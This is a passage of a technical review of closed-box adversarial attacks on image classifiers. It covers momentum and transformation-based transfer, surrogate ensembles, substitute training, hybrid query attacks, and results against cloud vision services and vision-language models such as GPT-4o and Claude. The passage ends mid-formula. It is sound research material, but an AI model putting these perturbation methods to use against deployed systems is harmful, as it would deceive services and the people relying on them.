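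In 2017, Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on 12 pairs of undefended ImageNet models, and its examples transferred better than those of FGSM and iterated FGSM on every pair. MI-FGSM examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 48.8% of the time, compared with 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for iterated FGSM. The method won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports that MI-FGSM's transfer rate levels off as the number of steps grows, whereas that of iterated FGSM falls.

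In the 2026 benchmark, momentum raised the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on the vision transformer. Momentum needs no extra gradient evaluations, and most later methods build on it.

### Averaging over neighbours and altered copies

Another way to ignore bumps in the surrogate's loss is to average the gradient over many images close to the current one. Variance tuning, for example, calculates

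V(x) = (average gradient over images near x) − ∇L(x, y)

and adds V to the gradient at x, which leaves the neighbourhood average. This is the gradient of the average loss in the neighbourhood, so the attacker climbs a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss. With momentum as well, variance tuning fooled VGG-16 on 70.8% of the photographs and the vision transformer on 31.9%.

The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also averages over neighbours, and it penalises changes of sign from one step to the next. It reached 84.6% and 46.3%. MEF, the best gradient-based method in the benchmark, searches for an image whose nearby images all have a high loss. It reached 95.3% and 68.4%. If the loss stays high across the whole region, a target model with a slightly different decision boundary is more likely to misclassify the image too.

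These attacks need far more computation. With 20 neighbours per step, a ten-step attack takes at least 200 gradient evaluations instead of ten.

Input transformations apply the same idea to larger changes. In the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM), the attacker resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work at several sizes and positions, so it can't depend on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. A resizing step followed by ResNet-50 is a classifier with a slightly different decision boundary from ResNet-50 alone. Averaging over many random resizes is therefore like attacking many similar surrogates without training them.

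Other methods translate copies of the image, multiply their pixel values by different factors, or mix in a little of another photograph. Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Wang and colleagues found that local changes like these improved transfer more than changes to the whole image. The best method in the benchmark, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations. Its examples fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time and the vision transformer 90.6%, nearly as often as they fooled the surrogate.

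### Attacking intermediate features

An attacker can also replace the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the surrogate's last layers. These layers may combine features in a way specific to that network. Feature-level attacks instead try to disrupt activations in a middle layer, whose features different networks are more likely to share in some form.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) first estimates which activations matter. The attacker masks random parts of the original image, computes the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to each activation, and averages over many masks. This gives a weight w_i for each activation a_i. The attacker then changes the image to minimise

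Σ w_i · a_i(x′)

which suppresses the activations that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. Random masking removes gradients that depend on small details of one picture.

The proof in the previous section shows that perturbations added directly to activations needn't transfer between networks. It doesn't rule out transfer for FIA, which changes the pixels and uses activations only to choose the change.

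The benefit depends heavily on how the attacker chooses the weights. FIA fooled VGG-16 on 71.2% of the photographs but the vision transformer on only 12.6%, a lower rate than plain MI-FGSM achieved. BFA, a later version that tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other models share, fooled the two models on 94.1% and 52.7%, respectively.

### Choosing a better surrogate

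The choice of surrogate can affect transfer as much as the choice of attack. Awad and colleagues tested eight small surrogates against 16 larger targets on 2,000 photographs. Adversarial examples transferred better from adversarially trained surrogates, whether or not the target was adversarially trained, so an attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained should use an adversarially trained surrogate. When both models were adversarially trained convolutional networks, the targets' accuracy fell to 9%.

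An attacker can also improve transfer by stopping the surrogate's training early. Miller and Vosoughi saved copies of a CIFAR-10 network throughout its training and attacked each one with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. MI-FGSM examples made on the fully trained ResNet-18 reduced five targets' accuracy to between 16% and 27%, while examples from the best partly trained copy reduced it to between 2% and 6%. In one test, the best copies came from epochs 20 to 40, while training finished after about 80 to 90. The best copy was nearly always the same for every target, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models of their own.

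Momentum made almost no difference when the surrogate was a partly trained ResNet-18. Iterated FGSM reduced a separately trained ResNet-18 to 2.20% accuracy and MI-FGSM reduced it to 2.23%, compared with 22.4% and 15.6% when the surrogate was fully trained. This suggests momentum and early stopping solve much the same problem. Early stopping also helped on ImageNet with four of the five surrogates, but with MobileNetV2 it made transfer slightly worse on three of five targets.

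Other methods change how the attacker computes the gradient without changing the surrogate's predictions. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the gradient can flow either through the block or around it. The Skip Gradient Method gives more weight to the path around. Linear backpropagation treats the ReLUs as linear when computing the gradient. In the benchmark, the Skip Gradient Method fooled VGG-16 on 73.2% of the photographs and linear backpropagation fooled it on 87.7%, but each fooled the vision transformer on only 18.9%. DRA instead retrains the surrogate so that its gradients point towards more typical images of a class, and it fooled the transformer on 75.3%.

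### How the methods compare

The table gives untargeted results from Wang and colleagues. Each attack used ResNet-50 as its surrogate, or a retrained version of it for DRA.

| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Iterated FGSM | Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
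| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Variance tuning | Neighbours | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |
| GRA | Neighbours | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |
| MEF | Flat regions | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| DIM | Resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| BSR | Shuffled blocks | 99.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 54.3% |
| OPS | Many transformations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |
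| FIA | Features | 98.0% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| BFA | Features | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| DRA | Retrained surrogate | 94.3% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 75.3% |

Every attack in the table from iterated FGSM onwards fools the surrogate on at least 94% of the photographs, but success on the vision transformer ranges from 7.5% to 90.6%. Success on the surrogate is therefore almost useless for predicting how well an attack transfers.

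Some published methods did worse than older ones. Variance tuning had an average success rate of 52.7% over all the models, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. AI-FGTM did worse even than MI-FGSM, which averaged 38.3%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Papers often leave out strong older baselines, and some compare a new input transformation only with gradient-based attacks, which tend to be weaker.

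The benchmark doesn't give every attack the same amount of computation, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much each attack uses. They also warn against comparing attacks from different families too directly, because an attacker can combine them. The success rate counts every wrong label, including those the target would have given the original photographs. This probably explains why even iterated FGSM "succeeded" on 39.7% of photographs against an adversarially trained model, and why most other attacks scored only slightly higher.

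Results also depend on which version of a network's weights researchers download. The software library torchvision now supplies ResNet weights that are more robust than the older ones, so Wang and colleagues recommend testing with the newer weights. They also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary image files before testing, because rounding pixel values can weaken a perturbation.

How strong a more recent attack looks depends on the baselines it is compared with. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes an image's compressed representation in the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, instead of changing its pixels directly. Decoding the altered representation tends to produce smooth changes over large areas, which may affect many architectures. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled a vision transformer on 71.3% of photographs,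 compared with 49.5% for BFA, the best of the seven other attacks tested. On VGG-16 it did slightly worse than BFA.

OPS wasn't among the seven, although it reached 90.6% in the benchmark on a similar set of photographs. The new attack also penalises changes above 16/255 instead of forbidding them, so some pixel values may exceed the limit set for the other attacks. It takes 150 steps with four random transformations each, or 600 gradient evaluations. Its perturbations do differ in being smooth, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the strongest transfer attack.

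### Targeted transfer

Making the target give one chosen label is still much harder. Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One of these, the Self-Universality attack, produced the chosen label every time on ResNet-50, but only 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on the vision transformer.

The Logit attack replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes, with the logit of the target class, which can keep rising throughout a long attack. It reached 22.8% on VGG-16 and 2.4% on the transformer. Everywhere Attack is designed to make the surrogate detect the target class in many parts of the image, so that a target model will detect it whichever parts that model relies on. It reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on the transformer.

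Wang and colleagues name Everywhere Attack as the state of the art among targeted input transformations, but in their results L2T ("learn to transform") outperformed it on all seven undefended targets, with 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on the vision transformer. L2T chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step and was not designed specifically for targeted attacks. Transformations that stop an attack from overfitting may therefore matter more than a specialised targeted method.

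### Attacking several models at once

A perturbation that fools several different surrogates is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. In 2016, Liu and colleagues were the first to generate adversarial examples against an ensemble of models. A large share of their targeted examples made a model outside the ensemble predict the chosen label, whereas targeted examples made on a single surrogate almost never did.

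The attacker can combine the models in three places:

- in the scores, by averaging p_k over the models, as Liu and colleagues did;
- in the logits, by averaging z_k and then applying the softmax;
- in the loss, by averaging L_k.

These choices give different gradients. Suppose one surrogate gives the target label a score of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The average score is 0.5, so its cross-entropy is only 0.69, while the average of the two losses is about 2.3. A small increase in the second model's score also lowers the average loss 50 times as much as it lowers the cross-entropy of the average score. With averaged scores, the attacker therefore gains little by working on the model that isn't yet fooled. Dong and colleagues compared all three methods and found that averaging the logits worked best.

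Using several surrogates helped considerably in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. Attacking four convolutional networks together raised the success rate on the vision transformer to 32.2%, from 14.5% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. On Swin, another transformer, the rate rose from 28.1% to 65.3%. But a stronger attack, OPS, helped more than the extra surrogates, reaching 90.6% and 96.3% on the same two targets with a single surrogate.

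The geometry of gradients suggests why more surrogates help, and why each addition helps less. As an illustration, suppose that all the models' gradients have the same length, and that any two of them, including the target's, have a cosine of ρ. Averaging the gradients of N surrogates gives a direction whose cosine with the target's gradient is

ρ · √(N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.1, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.10, 10 give 0.23 and 64 give 0.30. The cosine never exceeds √0.1, or about 0.32, however many surrogates the attacker adds. Averaging raises the cosine by cancelling what is specific to each surrogate, but the limit remains because the surrogates don't share what is specific to the target.

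Liu and colleagues measured lower cosines between ImageNet models, from 0.01 to 0.04. If ρ is 0.01, 64 surrogates raise the cosine from 0.01 to 0.06, and the ceiling is 0.10. The relative gain is larger than it is with a higher ρ, and the ceiling is further away.

### Up to 64 surrogates

Most earlier ensemble attacks used only a few models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the 2016 one, collected 64 pretrained image classifiers for *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They drew random ensembles of 1 to 64 models and ran targeted attacks on 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255, aiming for the labels cat, car, ship, deer and bird. They tested the attacks on seven models with architectures outside the ensemble, including Swin and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

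The success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates:

success rate ≈ a · log N + b

Each doubling of N therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two, but requires 32 extra models instead of one. The slope a depended mainly on the target's architecture, while b also varied with the chosen label and the attack's settings. With few surrogates, the results varied widely depending on which models were in the ensemble.

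This formula was fitted to measurements, not derived from a theorem. The team proved that the attack's average loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of 1/N, but the proof assumes that the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population as the target. They acknowledge that public ImageNet models don't meet this condition. The line must also flatten before the success rate reaches 100%. In untargeted tests, the researchers cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 because larger perturbations soon fooled the targets every time.

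Large ensembles also create a problem that small ones may not have. With MI-FGSM and up to 30 surrogates, the average gradient after ten steps shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew. The researchers call this gradient conflict and suggest that the individual gradients point in random directions and cancel out. But if 30 equally long gradients pointed in random directions, their average would still be about 1/√30, or 18%, as long as each one. For the average to fall almost to zero, the gradients must oppose one another or have become small themselves.

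To avoid gradient conflict, the team used the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which looks for a perturbation close to a good solution for every surrogate. The attacker takes a small step on each model in turn, scaling each gradient so that no model dominates. The total movement then sets the direction of a larger step. The team combined this with random changes to the image's frequencies. The clear logarithmic trend appeared only with methods that reduce gradient conflict, although MI-FGSM also improved as the ensemble grew.

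The advantage of such methods may depend on ensemble size. In the 2026 benchmark, with four surrogates and untargeted attacks, CWA fooled the vision transformer on 23.9% of photographs, compared with 32.2% for plain averaging.

Larger ensembles also helped against defended models, even though all the surrogates were ordinary models. Liu and colleagues report gains of more than 20% against adversarially trained models and more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations. The gain was more than 70% against another method that cleans the image first. These figures are apparently percentage points.

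Adversarial examples made with the same 64 classifiers could also mislead models that describe images in words, such as LLaVA, though these were harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. The researchers then switched to 12 versions of CLIP as surrogates, and changed each photograph to move its CLIP representations towards those of a picture of the target object. An automated judge counted the attack as a success if the target model's description mentioned that object. The table gives some of these results, for models that their developers have since replaced.

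| Model (2024) | Cat, 8/255 | Cat, 16/255 | Car, 8/255 | Car, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 99% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 91% | 18% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 92% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 48% | 88% | 21% | 48% |

The attack's average success rate on GPT-4o across the five objects was 86% at 16/255 and 47% at 8/255. The rate of over 90% claimed in the paper's summary holds for three of the five objects at 16/255. The judge's test was lenient, since a description could pass by mentioning the added object even if it also described the original scene correctly. A stricter test rejected any image that the model described as noisy or altered, and at 8/255 the attack still passed it more than 30% of the time for most objects.

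## What does an attacker gain by combining a surrogate with queries?

A transfer attack needs almost no queries, but when it fails, the attacker learns little about how to fix it. Querying the target lets the attacker keep correcting the attack, though at first the attacker doesn't know which changes matter. An attacker with both a surrogate and access to the target can use the target's outputs to build a better surrogate or use the surrogate to choose better queries.

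### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked services that they treated as returning only labels, without a pretrained model and with very little data. Their method, substitute training, works as follows:

1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
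2. The attacker chooses an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. The attacker submits the inputs to the target and records its labels.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on these labelled inputs.
5. For each input x that the target labelled k, the attacker adds a new input, x + λ · sign(∇p_k(x)), where p_k is the surrogate's score for class k.
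6. The attacker repeats steps 3 to 5 for several rounds, then makes adversarial examples on the surrogate and sends them to the target.

Step 5 is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the matrix of the gradients of all the scores. It produces new inputs in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly. The target's labels for these inputs help correct the surrogate's boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the queries instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

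Every round doubles the number of inputs. Starting with 100, the attacker has made 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a companion paper, introduced a method that limits this growth by extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs in each round after the first few. With three ordinary rounds and 400 new inputs in each of the next seven, the total is 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries.

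The first test was on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose architecture and weights they couldn't see. They then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and trained a surrogate from them. After six rounds, the surrogate classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but the service mislabelled 78.72% of the FGSM examples made on this surrogate with a budget of 0.3. When they started from 150 real MNIST digits instead, the service mislabelled 84.24%.

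They repeated the attack on digit classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's services. The table gives the share of FGSM examples that each classifier mislabelled, again with a budget of 0.3, though these results are now historical.

| Queries to train the surrogate | Type of surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
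| 2,000, with refinements | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with refinements | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The attacker makes these queries only once, to train the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues attacked 10,000 digits with each surrogate, so 800 training queries average 0.08 per digit, while score-based attacks typically need dozens or thousands of queries for every image.

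But these were easy tests. A budget of 0.3 allows clearly visible changes, both services already mislabelled about 8% of unaltered digits, and Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression. The method has worked poorly on harder tasks. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues say that such surrogates fail on complex image classification. DisGUIDE, a newer method for copying a model without its training data, uses at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. A defence can also limit the attack. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) reports that Papernot's attack fooled one defended classifier at most 69% of the time, even with a budget of 64/255, at which people could no longer recognise the images.

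A surrogate's accuracy is a poor predictor of its usefulness. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. The effect of the surrogate's architecture is less clear. Papernot and colleagues also concluded that it matters little, but in their MNIST results with a budget of 0.4, the transfer rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine architectures and was highest for a copy of the target's architecture.

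### How many queries a surrogate is worth

For photographs, an attacker can usually download a pretrained surrogate and save the queries for the attack itself. Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of a with the target's. An estimate from n random perpendicular directions has a cosine of about √(n/d), where d is the number of values in the image, so the surrogate's gradient is as good as an estimate from

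n = a²d directions

For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, a cosine of 0.1 is equivalent to measuring the slope along about 1,500 directions. This would take 1,500 queries at one query per slope, or 3,000 with two-sided differences. The cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 that Liu and colleagues measured between ImageNet models in 2016 are equivalent to only 15 to 240 directions. For smaller images, a cosine of 0.1 is equivalent to fewer directions, about 31 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on MNIST.

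The attacker can also measure the target's slope along the surrogate's gradient and along n random directions perpendicular to it. The squared cosines add up, so the combined estimate has a cosine of about

√(a² + n/d)

With a = 0.1 and 50 random directions, this is 0.102, compared with 0.018 for the random directions alone, so a good surrogate contributes far more to each step than the queries do. A poor surrogate with a = 0.01 adds almost nothing, raising the value only to 0.021.

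Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) considered using surrogate gradients in this way in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, but decided against it because the gradients of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models were almost perpendicular. That was reasonable for such small images, where a surrogate gradient with a cosine close to zero is only as useful as a few directions, but with large photographs the same cosine may make it as useful as hundreds.

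### Using the surrogate to choose directions

An attack that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2019 builds the surrogate's gradient into every query. If v is that gradient scaled to length 1, and r_i is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v, the attacker measures the target's slope along

u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i

and averages the results as in other random-direction estimates. With λ = 0 the surrogate plays no part, and with λ = 1 the attacker ignores every other direction. A large λ is risky when the surrogate is poor. If v is perpendicular to the target's gradient, including it only adds noise, and the cosine of the estimate falls by a factor of √(1 − λ). The loss is about 29% for λ = 0.5 and 68% for λ = 0.9. Suya and colleagues note that Cheng's attack worked for untargeted goals, but that another team had found little benefit from surrogate gradients in targeted ones.

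PARS-OPT, the label-only attack from 2025 that uses one or two surrogates, avoids a fixed weight. As in OPT, g(θ) is the distance to the target's boundary in direction θ, and the attacker wants to make it smaller. Xu and colleagues update the direction by

θ_new = θ̃ − (1/L) · [(∇g · v) v + Σ_j (∇g · p_j) p_j]

Here θ̃ lies between the current direction and the accumulated momentum, and L controls the step size. The vector v is a Sign-OPT estimate from random directions. Each p_j is the gradient of one surrogate's margin, taken at the point where the ray crosses that surrogate's boundary. The attacker then makes all the directions perpendicular to one another so that no part of the gradient counts twice.

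The attacker measures each slope ∇g · p_j on the target by turning the ray slightly and searching for the boundary again. If a surrogate's direction is useless, its slope is close to zero, so the direction hardly affects the update. The attacker wastes the queries used to measure it but doesn't move the wrong way. The benefit depends on the task. Two surrogates made the perturbation much smaller in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 with few queries, but hardly changed it in targeted attacks on Swin.

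Surrogates can also define a smaller space to search. Suppose the attacker collects k perpendicular directions from surrogate gradients, and the target's gradient keeps a fraction c of its length when projected onto the space they span. Measuring n of these directions, chosen at random, gives a cosine of about c · √(n/k) with the target's gradient. If k is 100 and c is 0.2, the attacker reaches a cosine of 0.1 with 25 directions instead of 1,500. But the cosine can never exceed c, and if no successful perturbation lies in that space, more queries won't help unless the attacker also searches outside it.

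Another approach computes gradients only on the surrogates and uses queries to find the best way to weight them. The attacker gives each surrogate a weight, creates an image that minimises the weighted sum of their losses, and sends it to the target. If the attack fails, the attacker changes a weight, makes a new image, and keeps the change if the target's output moves closer to the desired result. With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. The 2022 attack that averaged 2.9 queries per image on Google Cloud Vision uses this method.

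### Starting from a failed transfer attack

The simplest combination has also been one of the most effective. Suya and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on several surrogates and sent the result to the target. If the target was fooled, the attack ended after one query. If not, they started a score-based attack from the failed example, still measuring the perturbation from the original image.

They tested this hybrid attack with NES and with AutoZOOM, a more efficient variant of ZOO. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other datasets. Attacks on ordinary models targeted the least likely class, while those on the adversarially trained model were untargeted. All the surrogates were ordinary models. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per adversarial example found, first without the surrogates and then with them.

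| Target model | Direct transfer | Query attack | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.8% | AutoZOOM | 91.3% → 98.9% | 1,610 → 282 |
| MNIST | 62.8% | NES | 77.5% → 89.2% | 3,284 → 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | AutoZOOM | 92.9% → 98.2% | 1,203 → 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | NES | 98.8% → 99.8% | 1,091 → 340 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 95.4% → 98.0% | 44,354 → 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 100% → 100% | 18,797 → 14,430 |
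| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | AutoZOOM | 64.3% → 65.3% | 2,632 → 2,532 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.1% | NES | 38.1% → 38.0% | 7,371 → 7,317 |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, most of the reduction in queries came from images whose adversarial examples transferred directly from the surrogate. The remaining 36.4% needed an average of 934 queries each with NES, which makes the mean over all images 340 (0.364 × 934). Starting NES from the adversarial examples that failed to transfer also helped, since the same images needed 1,632 queries when it started from the originals. On ImageNet, where almost nothing transferred directly, nearly all of the 23% reduction with NES came from better starting points.

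The team also tried retraining the surrogates on the target's answers during the attack. Retraining helped against an adversarially trained MNIST model, but they found that only the better starting points were generally useful. An attacker who needs just a few successes can save more queries by choosing which images to attack first. To get 10 adversarial examples from a pool of 100 ImageNet photographs, attacking in a good order took over 70% fewer queries than attacking in a random order.

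Four years later, the same approach put Square Attack ahead of ODS-RGF, reversing a published ranking. ODS-RGF draws its search directions from surrogate gradients, and it needed fewer queries than Square Attack in its original evaluation. But Square Attack had no surrogates in that comparison. For the 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and ran it only on images for which direct transfer failed.

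| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | 100% | 117 |

The surrogates cut Square Attack's queries by 95%, to less than a tenth of what ODS-RGF needed. An open-box attacker might run PGD for 100 steps on each image, so with good surrogates, the gap between closed-box and open-box attackers can be small on an ordinary classifier. The result also suggests that clever ways of mixing surrogate gradients into the search may help less than trying a transfer attack first.

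Suya and colleagues used no surrogates when they adapted Square Attack to services that reveal only a few scores. This is the version that trailed SignFlip. NES's rule for when to shrink the perturbation made this version perform worse, so they replaced the rule with a threshold that halves after ten failures in a row.

### When the surrogate doesn't match the target

The hybrid attack saved less than 4% of the queries on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Suya and colleagues suspected that the surrogates relied on different features from the target, so they repeated the test with two adversarially trained surrogates. The saving rose from 3.8% to 20.5% with AutoZOOM and from 0.7% to 32.1% with NES.

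Against the ordinary model, these surrogates lowered the direct transfer rate from 63.6% to 18.4% and the saving with AutoZOOM from 77.1% to 35.7%. None of the 31 combinations of the five surrogates transferred well to both targets. These results conflict with Awad and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained surrogates work better whatever the target. Differences in attack goals may explain part of the conflict, since the attacks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model were targeted.

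Starting a query attack from an adversarial example crafted on a surrogate can work worse than starting from the original image. With ordinary surrogates and AutoZOOM, the original image was the better starting point for 269 of 1,000 images on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, but for at most 28 of 1,000 digits on MNIST.

Surrogates also don't help when no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, AutoZOOM succeeded on 7.5% of digits with or without surrogates, using about 50,000 queries per success. The best open-box attacks didn't do much better, leaving that model with over 88% accuracy, so the closed-box attacker's main disadvantage there was the number of queries it needed.

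When queries are scarce, a mismatch between the surrogates and the target can greatly reduce an attack's success. In 2026, Song and colleagues allowed 100 queries per image and tested MCGAttack, which trains a generator of perturbations on several surrogates and then adapts it to the target. It fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images, with a mean of 4.2 queries per success, but fooled Swin on only 23.8%. AdvFlow, which uses a generator but no surrogate classifiers, fooled ResNet-50 on 18.6% of images and Swin on 4.1%, so the surrogates helped against both targets.

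### Counting time as well as queries

Surrogates move work from the target to the attacker's own computer, and papers usually leave that work out of the comparison or count it in steps. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about time. They ran targeted transfer attacks on DenseNet-201 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images. SMI-FGSM, which combines gradients from different regions of the image, did slightly better per step than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM was almost twice as fast, so it did better when both had the same time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough.

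An attacker can't tell from the surrogates when to stop. In these tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost every time after a few steps, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept increasing. An attacker with a few queries could save the image at several steps and test each version on the target.

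The ranking of query attacks can also change when they are compared by running time instead of query count. On Inception v3, a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the target's answers to choose each query, beat RayS when queries were few, but RayS was far better for the same running time. MCGAttack also needs few queries but takes a long time to run. Song and colleagues measured about 19 hours of training before the first attack, and then more than 17 minutes for each image.

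## Do closed-box attacks work against commercial systems?

Researchers test most closed-box attacks on classifiers they run themselves, so they know the target's input size and which labels it can return. An attacker who uploads an image to a commercial service often knows neither. The service may also shrink, crop or recompress the image before classifying it, and each step can weaken the perturbation.

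Suppose a service halves the width and height of an image by averaging each block of four pixels. If the perturbation raises two of the four by 8 levels and lowers the other two by 8, the changes cancel. If the four signs are random, the typical change falls from 8 levels to 4. Only a perturbation that raises all four pixels or lowers all four keeps its full strength. An attacker can prepare for this by optimising over randomly resized copies of the image, as in DIM.

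Fees and rate limits mainly affect attackers who rely on queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker does the computation on their own machine and may need only one upload.

The labels can also make it unclear whether an attack has worked. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from Amazon's Rekognition. For an image of the digit zero, Rekognition returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", but no "zero". For a baseball, it gave "Sports" a score of 91.7%, "Sphere" 86.7% and "Baseball" 78.9%. Neither answer is wrong, but a test that checked only the top label would count both as errors.

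### Cloud services in 2022

Attackers had already used queries to fool Google Cloud Vision and several services that trained digit classifiers. Mao and colleagues ran the first large study of attacks on commercial services that rely only on transfer, targeting Google Cloud Vision, Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, and varied the architecture, depth, pretraining, training data and attack. They used 200 photographs for each of the 180 combinations, and so sent every service 36,000 adversarial examples. They also tested gender classification, which Google didn't offer, on photographs of faces.

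To score the answers, the researchers listed the labels that each service could reasonably return for each kind of object. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, or below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which tend to give lower scores. An image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and as matched if the answer included the surrogate's wrong label. An image could be matched without being misclassified because the services return several labels at once.

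| Service (2022) | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These figures are averages over all the settings with ResNet surrogates, so they show what an attacker who chose one of those settings at random could expect. The misclassification rate also includes any photographs the service would have got wrong without a perturbation. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the figures depend on ten kinds of object and a hand-made list of labels. In the gender test, average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%.

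The choice of attack mattered far more than how the surrogate was trained. In a regression, the service alone explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding pretraining and the type of training data raised this only to 65.6%, but adding the attack raised it to 89.9%. FGSM caused a misclassification rate about 7 percentage points higher than PGD did and 12 points higher than the Carlini and Wagner attack did. This agrees with laboratory results in which single-step attacks transferred better than plain iterated ones.

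Several other laboratory beliefs did not hold:

- Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates. On the cloud services, a surrogate of medium depth could do better than both shallower and deeper ones.
- VGG networks had seemed to be the best surrogates, but no architecture did best overall.
- Raising κ, the margin between logits in the Carlini and Wagner attack, often didn't help. The gap between the softmax scores predicted transfer better.
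- Researchers had linked transfer to the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. Its ℓ2 length turned out to have a much stronger correlation with success.

Mao and colleagues also argue that their matching rates contradict the belief that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their surrogates covered only ten classes, and for most of the attacks the "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, not one the attacker had chosen in advance.

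None of the nine attacks in the study used momentum or random transformations of the input, both of which make iterated attacks transfer much better. The low averages therefore apply to basic attacks on the services as they were in 2022.

### Matching the features of another image

Many people now use vision-language models to recognise images. These models have an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to answer questions. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their encoders, but anyone can download versions of CLIP.

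An attacker can use CLIP without knowing any of the target's labels. The attacker picks a second image, x_t, that shows what the model should "see", and solves

maximise Σ_f cos(f(x + δ), f(x_t)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

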